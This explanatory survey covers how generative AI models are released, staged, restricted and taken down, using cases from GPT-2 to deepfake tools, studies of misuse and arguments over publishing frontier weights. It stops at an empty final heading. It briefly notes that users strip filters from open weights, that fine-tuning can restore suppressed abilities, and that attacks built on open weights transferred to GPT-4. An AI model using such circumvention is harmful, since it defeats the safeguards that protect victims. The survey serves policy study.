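# What past takedowns and staged releases of generative AI tools teach about releasing model weights

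## How generative models are released, restricted and withdrawn

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video on request. Since 2018, their developers have tried most of the possible rules for who may use them and on what terms. Some kept a model to themselves or sold access to it through a website. Others published it for anyone to copy, and a few published a tool and then withdrew it after people misused it. Both supporters and opponents of publishing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, now cite this history.

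The core of a generative model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. A large model has billions of weights, stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the licence restricts their use. A hosted model runs only on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). Many people call open-weight models "open source", though Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that most publishers of weights withhold the training code and data.

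### What a publisher of weights gives up

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can log requests, filter prompts and outputs, suspend accounts, correct a fault for all users at once, or shut the service down. When OpenAI launched the image generator DALL-E 2, it filtered prompts and images and suspended suspicious users, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

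The publisher of weights can do none of this by default. The model runs on other people's machines, where the publisher cannot see the requests, and users can remove any filter that comes with the files. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a hosted provider can attach a watermark to each output, while someone running a local copy can leave it off. If the publisher later fixes a flaw in a new version, the old one still works for anyone who doesn't update. A company that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are out.

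The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and skill to run, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to concentrate among well-resourced actors. Many people also run open weights on rented servers. Companies that specialise in serving models know which ones they serve, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them. Hosting a model limits misuse only if the provider uses the controls it has, as the mass misuse of xAI's hosted Grok image editor showed in late 2025.

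Publishing weights also lets people change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples, changes what a finished model does at a small fraction of the original cost. A cheap and common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a few thin matrices, called an adapter, that the program adds to them. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The adapter is a small file that people can share separately and that gives the base model a new subject or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making an adapter that depicts a particular person takes as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

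Much of the recorded misuse is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images or videos of a person made or shared without that person's consent. Most of the NCII discussed here was made with AI.

### The steps of access

There are several steps between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. The scale below combines the one in Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) with the later version by Bengio and colleagues.

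| Step | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Read about the model, at most | Imagen (Google), at its announcement |
| Hosted application | Type requests into the provider's app or site | Midjourney |
| API | Send requests from other software | GPT-3 (OpenAI), at its launch |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train a custom version on the provider's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
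| Gated weights | Download the files once the developer approves | LLaMA 1 (Meta) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | DeepSeek R1 |
| Open weights, data and code | Also study and repeat the training | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Gated access limits a model to approved applicants, whether they use it on a hosted service or download it. The restriction is much more effective for a hosted model, because the provider can revoke an approval. Solaiman observes that any approved researcher can share a downloaded model, and the developer cannot fully track who does. Meta's LLaMA 1 leaked this way in March 2023. Solaiman still considers gating a barrier to sharing, though an unreliable one.

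A staged release widens access in steps, by model size, user group or feature, with checks between the steps. OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 is the standard example. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, dates its four steps to February, May, August and November 2019, each with a larger version of the model. The time between steps is meant for research and monitoring, and Solaiman thinks that substantial research on social effects generally needs weeks or months, sometimes years. A leak can end a staged release early. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted phase.

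Access can also be reduced, through withdrawals or takedowns. In a withdrawal, a developer stops offering its tool. In a takedown, a host or platform removes a tool, model or community that others put there. The most important platforms here are model hosts, websites such as Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub where people share model files. Neither a withdrawal nor a takedown deletes copies that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless consider removal by hosts a significant barrier for casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look, though motivated ones can still find a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere.

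### How anyone could know that a decision changed misuse

People often conflate three claims about withdrawing an app for making fake nudes: that the app stays unavailable, that misuse falls in the forum where its users used to gather, and that misuse falls overall. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. Copies of the app may turn up within days, and even if it stays unavailable, misuse may fall in the forum without falling overall.

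Displacement, in which misuse moves to another tool or site when one closes, comes between the second claim and the third. It is easy to miss when watching only one possible destination. When internet providers cut off an extremist forum in August 2022, activity shifted at once to the messaging service Telegram, but *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found no significant effect on a rival forum.

**Counts of reports** are the easiest figures to find and probably the easiest to misread. In the United States, online services report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise in NCMEC reports involving generative AI from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million for 2025, but more than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had scanned images and videos from the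 public web before training its own models on them. None of Amazon's reports concerned material produced by a model. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports and retracted the remaining 99.6% as false positives.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society blames the design of the reporting form. The form has a single checkbox for generative AI, which a service ticks whether it is reporting an old image in a training set, a new image from a model, or a text prompt for such an image.

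The reports from everyone else still cover several kinds of conduct. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists more than 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material, over 30,000 of attempts to generate it from uploaded images and text prompts, and over 145,000 of users altering existing abuse files with AI tools. About 133,000 more gave too little information to tell how AI was involved. All the categories together come to about 330,000, nearly five times the 2024 figure, but the totals don't show how much of that increase comes from more abuse and how much from better detection. Changes in reporting law also affect the numbers. Platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Congress had made such reports compulsory in between, and NCMEC attributes the increase to the law.

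**Counts of tools or downloads** measure supply. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for depicting identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. That is good evidence that the tools were easy to get and popular. It doesn't give the number of images or victims, since one download can lead to thousands of pictures or none, and the count leaves out whatever people exchange in private. The count can also mislead anyone studying takedowns, because when a host deletes a model, the public count drops to zero while every downloaded copy keeps working. Kamachee and colleagues use a less direct measure of harm, search hits for adult content by model, and state their assumption that a model's use for sexual content in general is an informative proxy for its use in NCII.

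**Before-and-after comparisons** come closest to measuring the effect of a release, restriction or takedown, provided that they include a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. For example, if misuse was growing by 10% a month and a takedown stopped that growth, comparing only the levels before and after would show no effect.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, show how to build the missing estimate. They studied three forums after a large site for sexual deepfakes shut down in May 2025, counting new posts week by week for 48 weeks and, where the forum allowed it, new contributors and requests. Each forum also has sections for ordinary pornography. The authors looked for a blend of those sections that followed the deepfake section closely before the shutdown, a method known as synthetic control.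 In its standard form, with Yₜ for deepfake posts in week t, Xⱼₜ for posts in ordinary section j and sⱼ for that section's share in the blend, the estimated effect in any later week is

Yₜ − Σⱼ sⱼXⱼₜ

A lasting negative gap would mean suppression. On all three forums the gap was positive, which fits displacement.

One weakness of the method is that it assumes the event did not affect the ordinary sections. It also cannot separate the effect of the site's closure on 5 May from that of the House of Representatives passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal ban on publishing NCII, on 28 April (the Act became law on 19 May). On one forum, posting had begun to rise before either event. Growth on the three forums also does not necessarily mean growth overall, because the total leaves out the posts that the closed site would have carried.

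### Marginal risk and replication lag

Even a perfect count of misuse wouldn't show how much of it to attribute to one release. People made fake nudes in Photoshop long before image generators existed. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every developer compares a new model with one that somebody else published last month, each increase in risk can look negligible while the total keeps growing.

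The baseline also changes with what competitors do. The time between one developer announcing a capability and someone else releasing it openly, called replication lag, roughly limits how long one company can keep that capability out of general circulation by holding back. CSET reports that several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part while OpenAI was still releasing it in stages.

For current language models, the usual proxy is how long open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag depends on the capability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap in cybersecurity about twice as long as Raschka's for the best model. A developer worried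 about a particular danger therefore needs to know the lag in the relevant capability, and a general benchmark may be a poor guide to it.

### Main cases, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Tool, model or site | Action |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Deepfake community on Reddit | Reddit banned it |
| February–November 2019 | GPT-2 (text) | OpenAI released it in four sizes |
| June 2019 | DeepNude (undressing app) | Its developer withdrew it |
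| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (images) | OpenAI launched it as a hosted model |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.0 (images) | Stability AI published the weights |
| November 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 (images) | Stability AI published weights trained on filtered data |
| March 2023 | LLaMA 1 (text) | Meta's gated weights reached the public |
| July 2023 | SDXL (images) | Stability AI published the weights |
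| May 2025 | A leading site for sexual deepfakes | It closed after a service provider cut it off |
| May 2025 | Models of real people on Civitai | Civitai banned them |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss (text) | OpenAI published the weights |
| September 2025 | VibeVoice (speech) | Microsoft withdrew the code |
| January 2026 | Grok image editing | xAI restricted it |

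## What people conclude from the record

Supporters of staged release think it gives people time to prepare and teaches developers caution. Critics of withholding models reply that others soon rebuild them, and that people working on defences lack access in the meantime. Researchers who study deepfake abuse argue that even imperfect barriers reduce misuse. Researchers concerned with large-scale disasters argue that developers should not publish the weights of some future models, because nobody can take them back.

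### Staged release buys time and builds caution

When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company spread the release over nine months so that its staff could study the risks of each version before publishing a larger one, outside researchers could work on countermeasures, and the public could learn to be a little more suspicious of what it read. OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to study how readers respond to the text, how extremists might use it, how biased it is and how easily software can detect it.

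The argument for staged release assumes that a new capability does little harm at first, because people need time to turn it into a working tool, and that others will use that time to prepare. If both assumptions are true, a developer can reduce harm by slowing access, even if it eventually publishes everything.

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, support the first premise by tracing how a capability such as voice cloning comes to be misused regularly. Scammers must first hear of it and believe it would help them. They then need someone who can reproduce and adapt it, and a way to fit it into their existing work. A gang that runs phone scams, for example, can add a cloned voice without changing much else. They will keep using it only if it is profitable. Any of these stages can delay misuse for years. By 2019, Face2Face, a technique for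 changing a person's expressions in live video, was three years old, and no one had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an access ratchet, because wider access is hard to reverse, and misuse is much harder to address once a tool is easy to use and profitable. Delays can slow it. But they do not recommend any particular release policy, and they list several obstacles to restricting research. Two papers that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. Progress often comes in steps so small that there is no obvious place to stop. Researchers who ignore an agreement to hold back may gain an advantage over those who keep it.

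Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave another reason for staged release in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He expected the field to one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and it had none, so OpenAI was creating one. Solaiman and colleagues report that the makers of Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news, also released it in steps, and that Hugging Face kept some of its own language models private. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. According to CSET, he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. His case is the clearest sign that OpenAI's example influenced anyone, since Grover's makers and Hugging Face might have been careful anyway.

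*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a more formal version, in which a neutral "staged release board" decides who gets early access. Outside auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

Solaiman and colleagues concede that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published the small version, because motivated people could replicate the larger ones. Staging the release could therefore only delay access to them. OpenAI also saw people discussing misuse on public forums and attributed this to press coverage of the warning in its announcement. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard, but they point out that public concern may also push platforms and phone companies to build defences.

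Clark now draws more cautious conclusions from the GPT-2 episode. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, looks back on the "very confident claims" that he and his colleagues made. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's comparison with financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it. In the extract reprinted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark disagrees with proposals to license AI development, or to make large open models harder and more expensive to deploy, because governments rarely give back powers they have gained. He still supports one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the capabilities and social effects of AI.

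### Withholding fails, or hurts defenders more than attackers

According to CSET, policy specialists mostly welcomed OpenAI's 2019 decision, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for publicity that made the work harder to check. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) notes that OpenAI itself called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

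The critics argue that withholding a model hardly slows the people most able to do harm, because they can build it themselves. They say it does slow work on defences, because researchers with small budgets can't build their own. They conclude that publishing the model makes society safer, or at least no less safe.

Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguishes destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Societies have to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing how a bomb works does not protect anyone from it. Zhang thinks Photoshop did so little damage because people are protected by knowing that photographs can be faked. He expects text generators to follow the same course, and expects open release to spread awareness of fake text faster than a research blog could. He would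 accept a short delay for an especially dangerous deceptive tool, as long as the developer committed to a release date.

*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, objected to the widespread assumption that access to AI is good in itself. Later misuse exposed another gap in Zhang's argument. Public awareness protects viewers from being fooled, but it does much less for someone whose classmates are passing around a nude of her that everyone knows is fake.

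Zellers (2019), Grover's lead developer, makes the argument about defenders in more detail in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. Zellers writes that the largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist would build something bigger. The same weights also worked very well as a detector of machine-written news. Zellers considered letting researchers query the model without seeing its weights, but thought this would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research on defences. Vanya Cohen, who helped replicate GPT-2 at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding such models slows work on countermeasures more than it slows replication.

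When Zellers wrote, however, his team had published only the smaller models and had given the largest to more than 30 research groups that had applied for it. He disliked making up the rules alone and wanted the research community to agree on norms that would discourage the release of attacks without defences.

Leahy and two others founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, in 2020 to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. In a statement to the US Senate, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said the founders thought the decision not to release GPT-3 was stifling research on the abilities, limitations and biases of such models.

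EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* says that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that simply scaling up a known design would work. EleutherAI also expects the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm from such technologies, and assumes that those actors can pay for their own model. These percentages are guesses, but the argument depends on them. If they are about right, keeping weights private mainly stops people who would have done little harm, along with safety researchers who need to look inside a large model. EleutherAI also suspects that companies find caution convenient, since they can easily put a model behind a paid API and call that a contribution to safety.

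The group was willing to publish a GPT-3-like model partly because GPT-3 already existed and had not led to disaster. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do. Its argument therefore applies to capabilities that others already have and does not generally justify publishing the most advanced model in the world. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on one of its later models, accepts that release may speed up work on capabilities but judges the benefits to be greater.

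### Measuring what a release adds

The claim that withholding a model achieves little is a claim about marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues offer the most systematic way to test it. Their framework has six steps: describing the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the ease of defending against it, and the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. The baseline can be either closed models or older technology. In February 2024 they applied the framework to two examples and got opposite results.

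| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Individuals, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
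| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | The authors knew of no successful malicious use of open models | Heavy use already; fine-tuned models let non-experts depict a chosen person |
| 5. Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models | Containing the base models is not feasible; removing specialised models and images is |
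| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not tip the balance | Misuse of models already released will continue, and may move to small or encrypted platforms |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and judged six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but it does not establish on its own that open models add risk.

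The result for software flaws is a judgment about the models of early 2024. Open-weight models have since become far better at cybersecurity, and the assumptions in the last row need rechecking whenever models improve. The result for intimate images shows that the framework can support a case against a release as easily as one for it. The framework also requires an analyst to examine how well closed models' safeguards work rather than assume those models are safe.

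Kapoor and colleagues also explain why the framework cannot determine whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of open models, which in their view include more competition, more research and less concentrated power over what models may do. It covers only known kinds of misuse. It also cannot make developers, model hosts and social media companies act together, even when it shows that they need to.

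### When publishing helps attackers most

Many of the critics in 2019 borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually publish it after giving the vendor time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether the same reasoning works for AI. They consider how easily attackers and defenders could each get the knowledge anyway, and how well each could use it. For defenders, they also consider how many extra people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

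Software flaws do well on most of these counts. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw on their own. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users.

Deceptive media are harder to defend against than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is useful, deeply rooted and impossible to change quickly. Warning the public helps somewhat, but people who learn to distrust fakes may start to distrust genuine recordings too. Attackers can train their models to evade detection software, and checking phone calls for cloned voices might mean monitoring everyone's conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research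 with potential for misuse will do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. This conclusion leaves out the other benefits of publication.

Shevlane and Dafoe also give a more precise answer to the claim that determined attackers will build a model anyway. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a model but could not have produced it. For model weights, these are mainly people who could not afford to train the model themselves. EleutherAI's argument focuses on actors above the zone, who could build a model without help. Shevlane and Dafoe think an assessment should count everyone who might do harm, including the many with less money and talent.

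They disagree with the marginal-risk approach on one point. They argue that a developer should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make, and should not excuse a release on the grounds that someone else would soon publish the same thing or that similar work is already available. This rule is sensible where developers influence one another or might agree on common standards. It is less persuasive for a developer who is sure that a competitor will publish next week, because holding back then sacrifices the benefits of release and prevents very little.

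### Imperfect barriers still cut misuse

In the 2026 version of their paper on video deepfakes, Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful after an unsafe model becomes available. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reason that many perpetrators of deepfake NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and that such people often give up or never start if a tool is hard to find or use. A small number of developers and model hosts supply most of the tools, so these companies can prevent a good deal of misuse by making it more difficult, even though determined users will get through.

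The paper compares this with digital piracy. Pirated material is always available somewhere, yet the paper cites research in which removing links to it from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison supports the claim that inconvenience changes what casual users do. It is less useful for predicting how many would give up, because someone who can't easily pirate a film can buy it legally, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legitimate alternative.

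Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely used tools shape what users expect and what later developers build on. Their example is LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions from the web that was released in March 2022. Researchers found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had used the original to train models that people still use. Kamachee and colleagues think careful early choices can spread in the same way, and that treating the situation as hopeless gives companies a pretext for a race to the bottom.

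They want developers to filter sexual material out of training data, train models to suppress what remains, and test whether fine-tuning can bring it back. A developer could also run a model as a hosted service first and fix problems before publishing the weights. In the public reports on ten popular open-weight video generators, they found no mention of a staged release or any training to suppress sexual content. Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, but outsiders cannot tell.

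Hosts, in turn, should look for models made for NCII and remove them. Laws can add pressure. For example, an Arkansas act of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards against such use. This standard would make little sense unless imperfect safeguards counted too.

None of this is a case against open weights. Kamachee and colleagues think powerful open-weight models are probably inevitable and valuable for safety research and for spreading power more widely. They also accept that some measures, such as staged deployment, would burden academics and small developers more than large companies.

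### Some weights should stay unpublished

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reaches a stricter conclusion about a narrower group of models. It considers future systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks and could help someone cause serious physical harm or disrupt essential services, for instance through a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure.

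They argue that nobody can undo a release of weights, and that safety tests on the original model do not show what the released one might become, because skilled users can train in new dangerous abilities. They expect some future models to be capable enough for this to put many lives at risk. They also argue that developers can offer many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as special access for researchers and outside auditors. They conclude that developers should not publish the weights of those models, "at least initially", but might do so later, once society is better protected.

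The paper cites Shevlane and Dafoe for the claim that openness favours attackers more in AI than in ordinary software. It adds that a software update normally benefits the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do, so the people who most need to install it have the least reason to. The paper also estimates that Meta's Llama 2 70B, an open-weight language model from 2023, cost $1.7–3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Publishing weights can also make other companies' models easier to attack. In 2023, researchers used open weights to develop attacks that also worked on closed models, including GPT-4.

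Seger and colleagues treat staged release as a test that a model can fail, which is a different purpose from the one it had for GPT-2. If a developer has to keep adding safeguards while the model runs on the developer's own servers, that is strong evidence that people would misuse an open version, where those safeguards would be easy to bypass. They acknowledge that the test delays the benefits of open release and may let competitors take the market.

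"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" argued in 2023 that existing models probably fell short of the most extreme dangers, and that open release had so far done much more good than harm in most software and AI development. Its case for caution therefore rests less on the past record than on inferences about what stronger models could do and on the irreversibility of release, which Kapoor and colleagues also accept. Because voluntary restraint might fail, the paper calls for governments to assess risks and enforce limits where the stakes are high enough. Clark's objection to licensing applies especially to that proposal.

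### Where the views part

These groups overlap more than they appear to. Ovadya also co-wrote Seger and colleagues' paper, and Biderman co-wrote both Kapoor and colleagues' framework and Kamachee and colleagues' paper on barriers. Zhang would restrict destructive technologies that are sufficiently dangerous, and EleutherAI would not have released a model of unprecedented size. Most of the remaining disagreement is about six questions.

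- Does anyone use the time that a delay buys? Solaiman and colleagues hoped that researchers and the public would prepare, while Cohen thought that withholding held the defenders up. Defences that people built during a delay, and would not otherwise have had in time, would be the best evidence for staging.
- Does one developer's restraint matter if another releases a similar model? EleutherAI thought not, at least for well-funded attackers. The answer depends on the replication lag, on how many would-be misusers rely on published weights, and on whether developers follow each other's example.
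- Do safeguards built into the weights last? Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way in 2023 to stop people from circumventing them. Kamachee and colleagues agree that most current methods are brittle but value the effort that they demand of a misuser. For fake nudes, it matters how many people will make that effort. For a biological weapon, one capable group might be enough.
- Does withdrawing a tool work? The answer depends on how many copies are already out and how easily newcomers can find one.
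- Do takedowns by hosts reduce misuse or move it? Kapoor and colleagues support removing models made for NCII, yet expect some misuse to continue on smaller or encrypted platforms.
- Do cases about fake images, voices and text bear on frontier models at all? They show how quickly files spread and how people respond to obstacles, which may hold for any model. They say much less about rare disasters. A barrier that turned away nine in ten casual users would prevent a great many fake nudes, but it might do almost nothing about a small, well-funded group planning an attack.

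## Whether staged release bought time that was used

OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nearly nine months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, on 7 April 2026, and kept models of that strength from the general public for nine weeks. Both companies hoped that others would use the delay to prepare. In 2019 researchers used the delay mainly to measure the danger, and found no defence that OpenAI thought could work by itself. In 2026 defenders fixed hundreds of flaws in widely used software, but found far more than they could fix.

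### GPT-2's four steps

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, which OpenAI gives in parameters (individual weights). In February 2019 the company published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, and code for producing text with it. It kept back the larger models, the training data and the training code. (Early announcements put the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. OpenAI later gave 124, 355 and 774 million.)

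At that point OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the larger models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) promised only a further public discussion in six months. The company hoped that withholding these models would limit how many organisations reproduced them at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

In May OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model and began calling the process a staged release. It had been looking at how easily people with different skills could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the text needed, how people were using the small model, and how soon others might publish something similar. It judged the medium model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the largest, and thought that many groups could already train a comparable model. It also published about 250,000 sample texts for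 each model and sampling method, so that outsiders could study the output even of the models it was withholding.

OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, six months after the first release. By then it had early results from its four research partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. It had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. OpenAI planned to release the largest model within a few months, but said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model or a partner's findings could change the plan.

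OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Other developers had published larger language models since August, so withholding this one protected little. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release. It also wanted to help researchers detect text generated by GPT-2, which critics had been asking for since February.

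OpenAI's announcements never specified a test result or incident that would stop the next step, so it is hard to judge the process as a safety test.

### What the partners and the detector showed

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether they found GPT-2's news articles credible. In the experiment that OpenAI cited in August, a person generated the samples and periodically picked some to show readers, as a real disinformation team might. In one group, 72% of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

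The Cornell researchers also compared model sizes. Text from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, text from the 774-million model 6.72, and text from the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the top two made it more inclined to release the full model. That difference is a reasonable estimate of what the last step would add, but credibility rose by 0.84 points between the 355-million model and the full one, and 0.65 of those points came with the 774-million model, which OpenAI had published in August. Bengio and colleagues warn about this cumulative effect, which here occurred within a single staged release.

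Whether people believe a text, as measured in the survey, is also weak evidence of whether it would harm them. A propagandist needs people to see an article and usually to act on it, and the Cornell scores measure neither.

Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned versions of it on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models wrote propaganda for each. Automated detectors were not very accurate on this text, but OpenAI reported that the detectors' results could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a machine. The test showed that a competent team with access to the weights could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. It did not show how many extremist groups had such a team, or why they would prefer a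 machine to their own writers.

OpenAI did the main work on detection itself. It trained RoBERTa, an existing language model suited to classifying text, to distinguish the full model's output from web pages in GPT-2's training set. The detector caught about 95% of the machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues report that the accuracy of a simpler detector, based on counts of words and word pairs, fell from 88% on the smallest model's text to 74% on the largest's.

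A rate of 95% is still too low for a platform that checks millions of posts. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and that the detector misclassifies 5% of the machine-written posts and 5% of the human ones. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts. In August OpenAI had estimated that a system in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, people would have written about one in eleven of the flagged posts in this example. OpenAI concluded that platforms would have to combine detectors with human judgement, information about where a text came from, and public education.

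These studies are a partial answer to the complaint that secrecy holds back defenders. Anyone could train a detector on the sample texts that OpenAI published in May. But fine-tuning makes a model's text harder to detect, and outsiders could not fine-tune the largest model to study the problem. OpenAI had given that model to its partners, including the team in Texas, which was working on this question. Staging therefore slowed some defensive research, but it also led to other research that might not have happened so soon.

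### Two students and Grover's code

Outsiders published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they made it at Brown University. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two master's students who led the work, had no previous experience in language modelling.

OpenAI had not released its training data, but it had said that it collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. The students collected pages in the same way, removed near-duplicates and very short documents, and published the resulting dataset as well. They adapted Grover's training code and hardly changed its settings. On most standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

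Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of replication at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated. They argued that a great many others could do the same, so a delay that relied on replication being difficult would fail. Like Grover's makers, they also expected the weights to help defenders.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had presented Grover in May 2019 and were as careful with its weights as OpenAI was with GPT-2's. Yet OpenAI's description of its data and Grover's code gave the students almost everything they needed except the computers. Ovadya and Whittlestone had warned that harmless publications can become risky in combination, and this is a clear example.

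OpenAI notes that the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, explaining that this was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. This is evidence that other developers also began holding back larger models, but it suggests that the size they are willing to release rises with the largest model already public.

Because of the Brown copy, OpenAI's policy kept a model of full GPT-2 strength from the general public for about six months, not nine. The barrier would have fallen considerably within a few years anyway. Willison (2024) reports that by May 2024, code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20.

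People in the field disagreed in August about what the delay had achieved. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging was not very useful for a model others could replicate so easily, but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of Grover, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research coalition that includes OpenAI, thought the experiment had revealed many subtle points about when and how to publish risky research.

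### What "no strong evidence of misuse" can show

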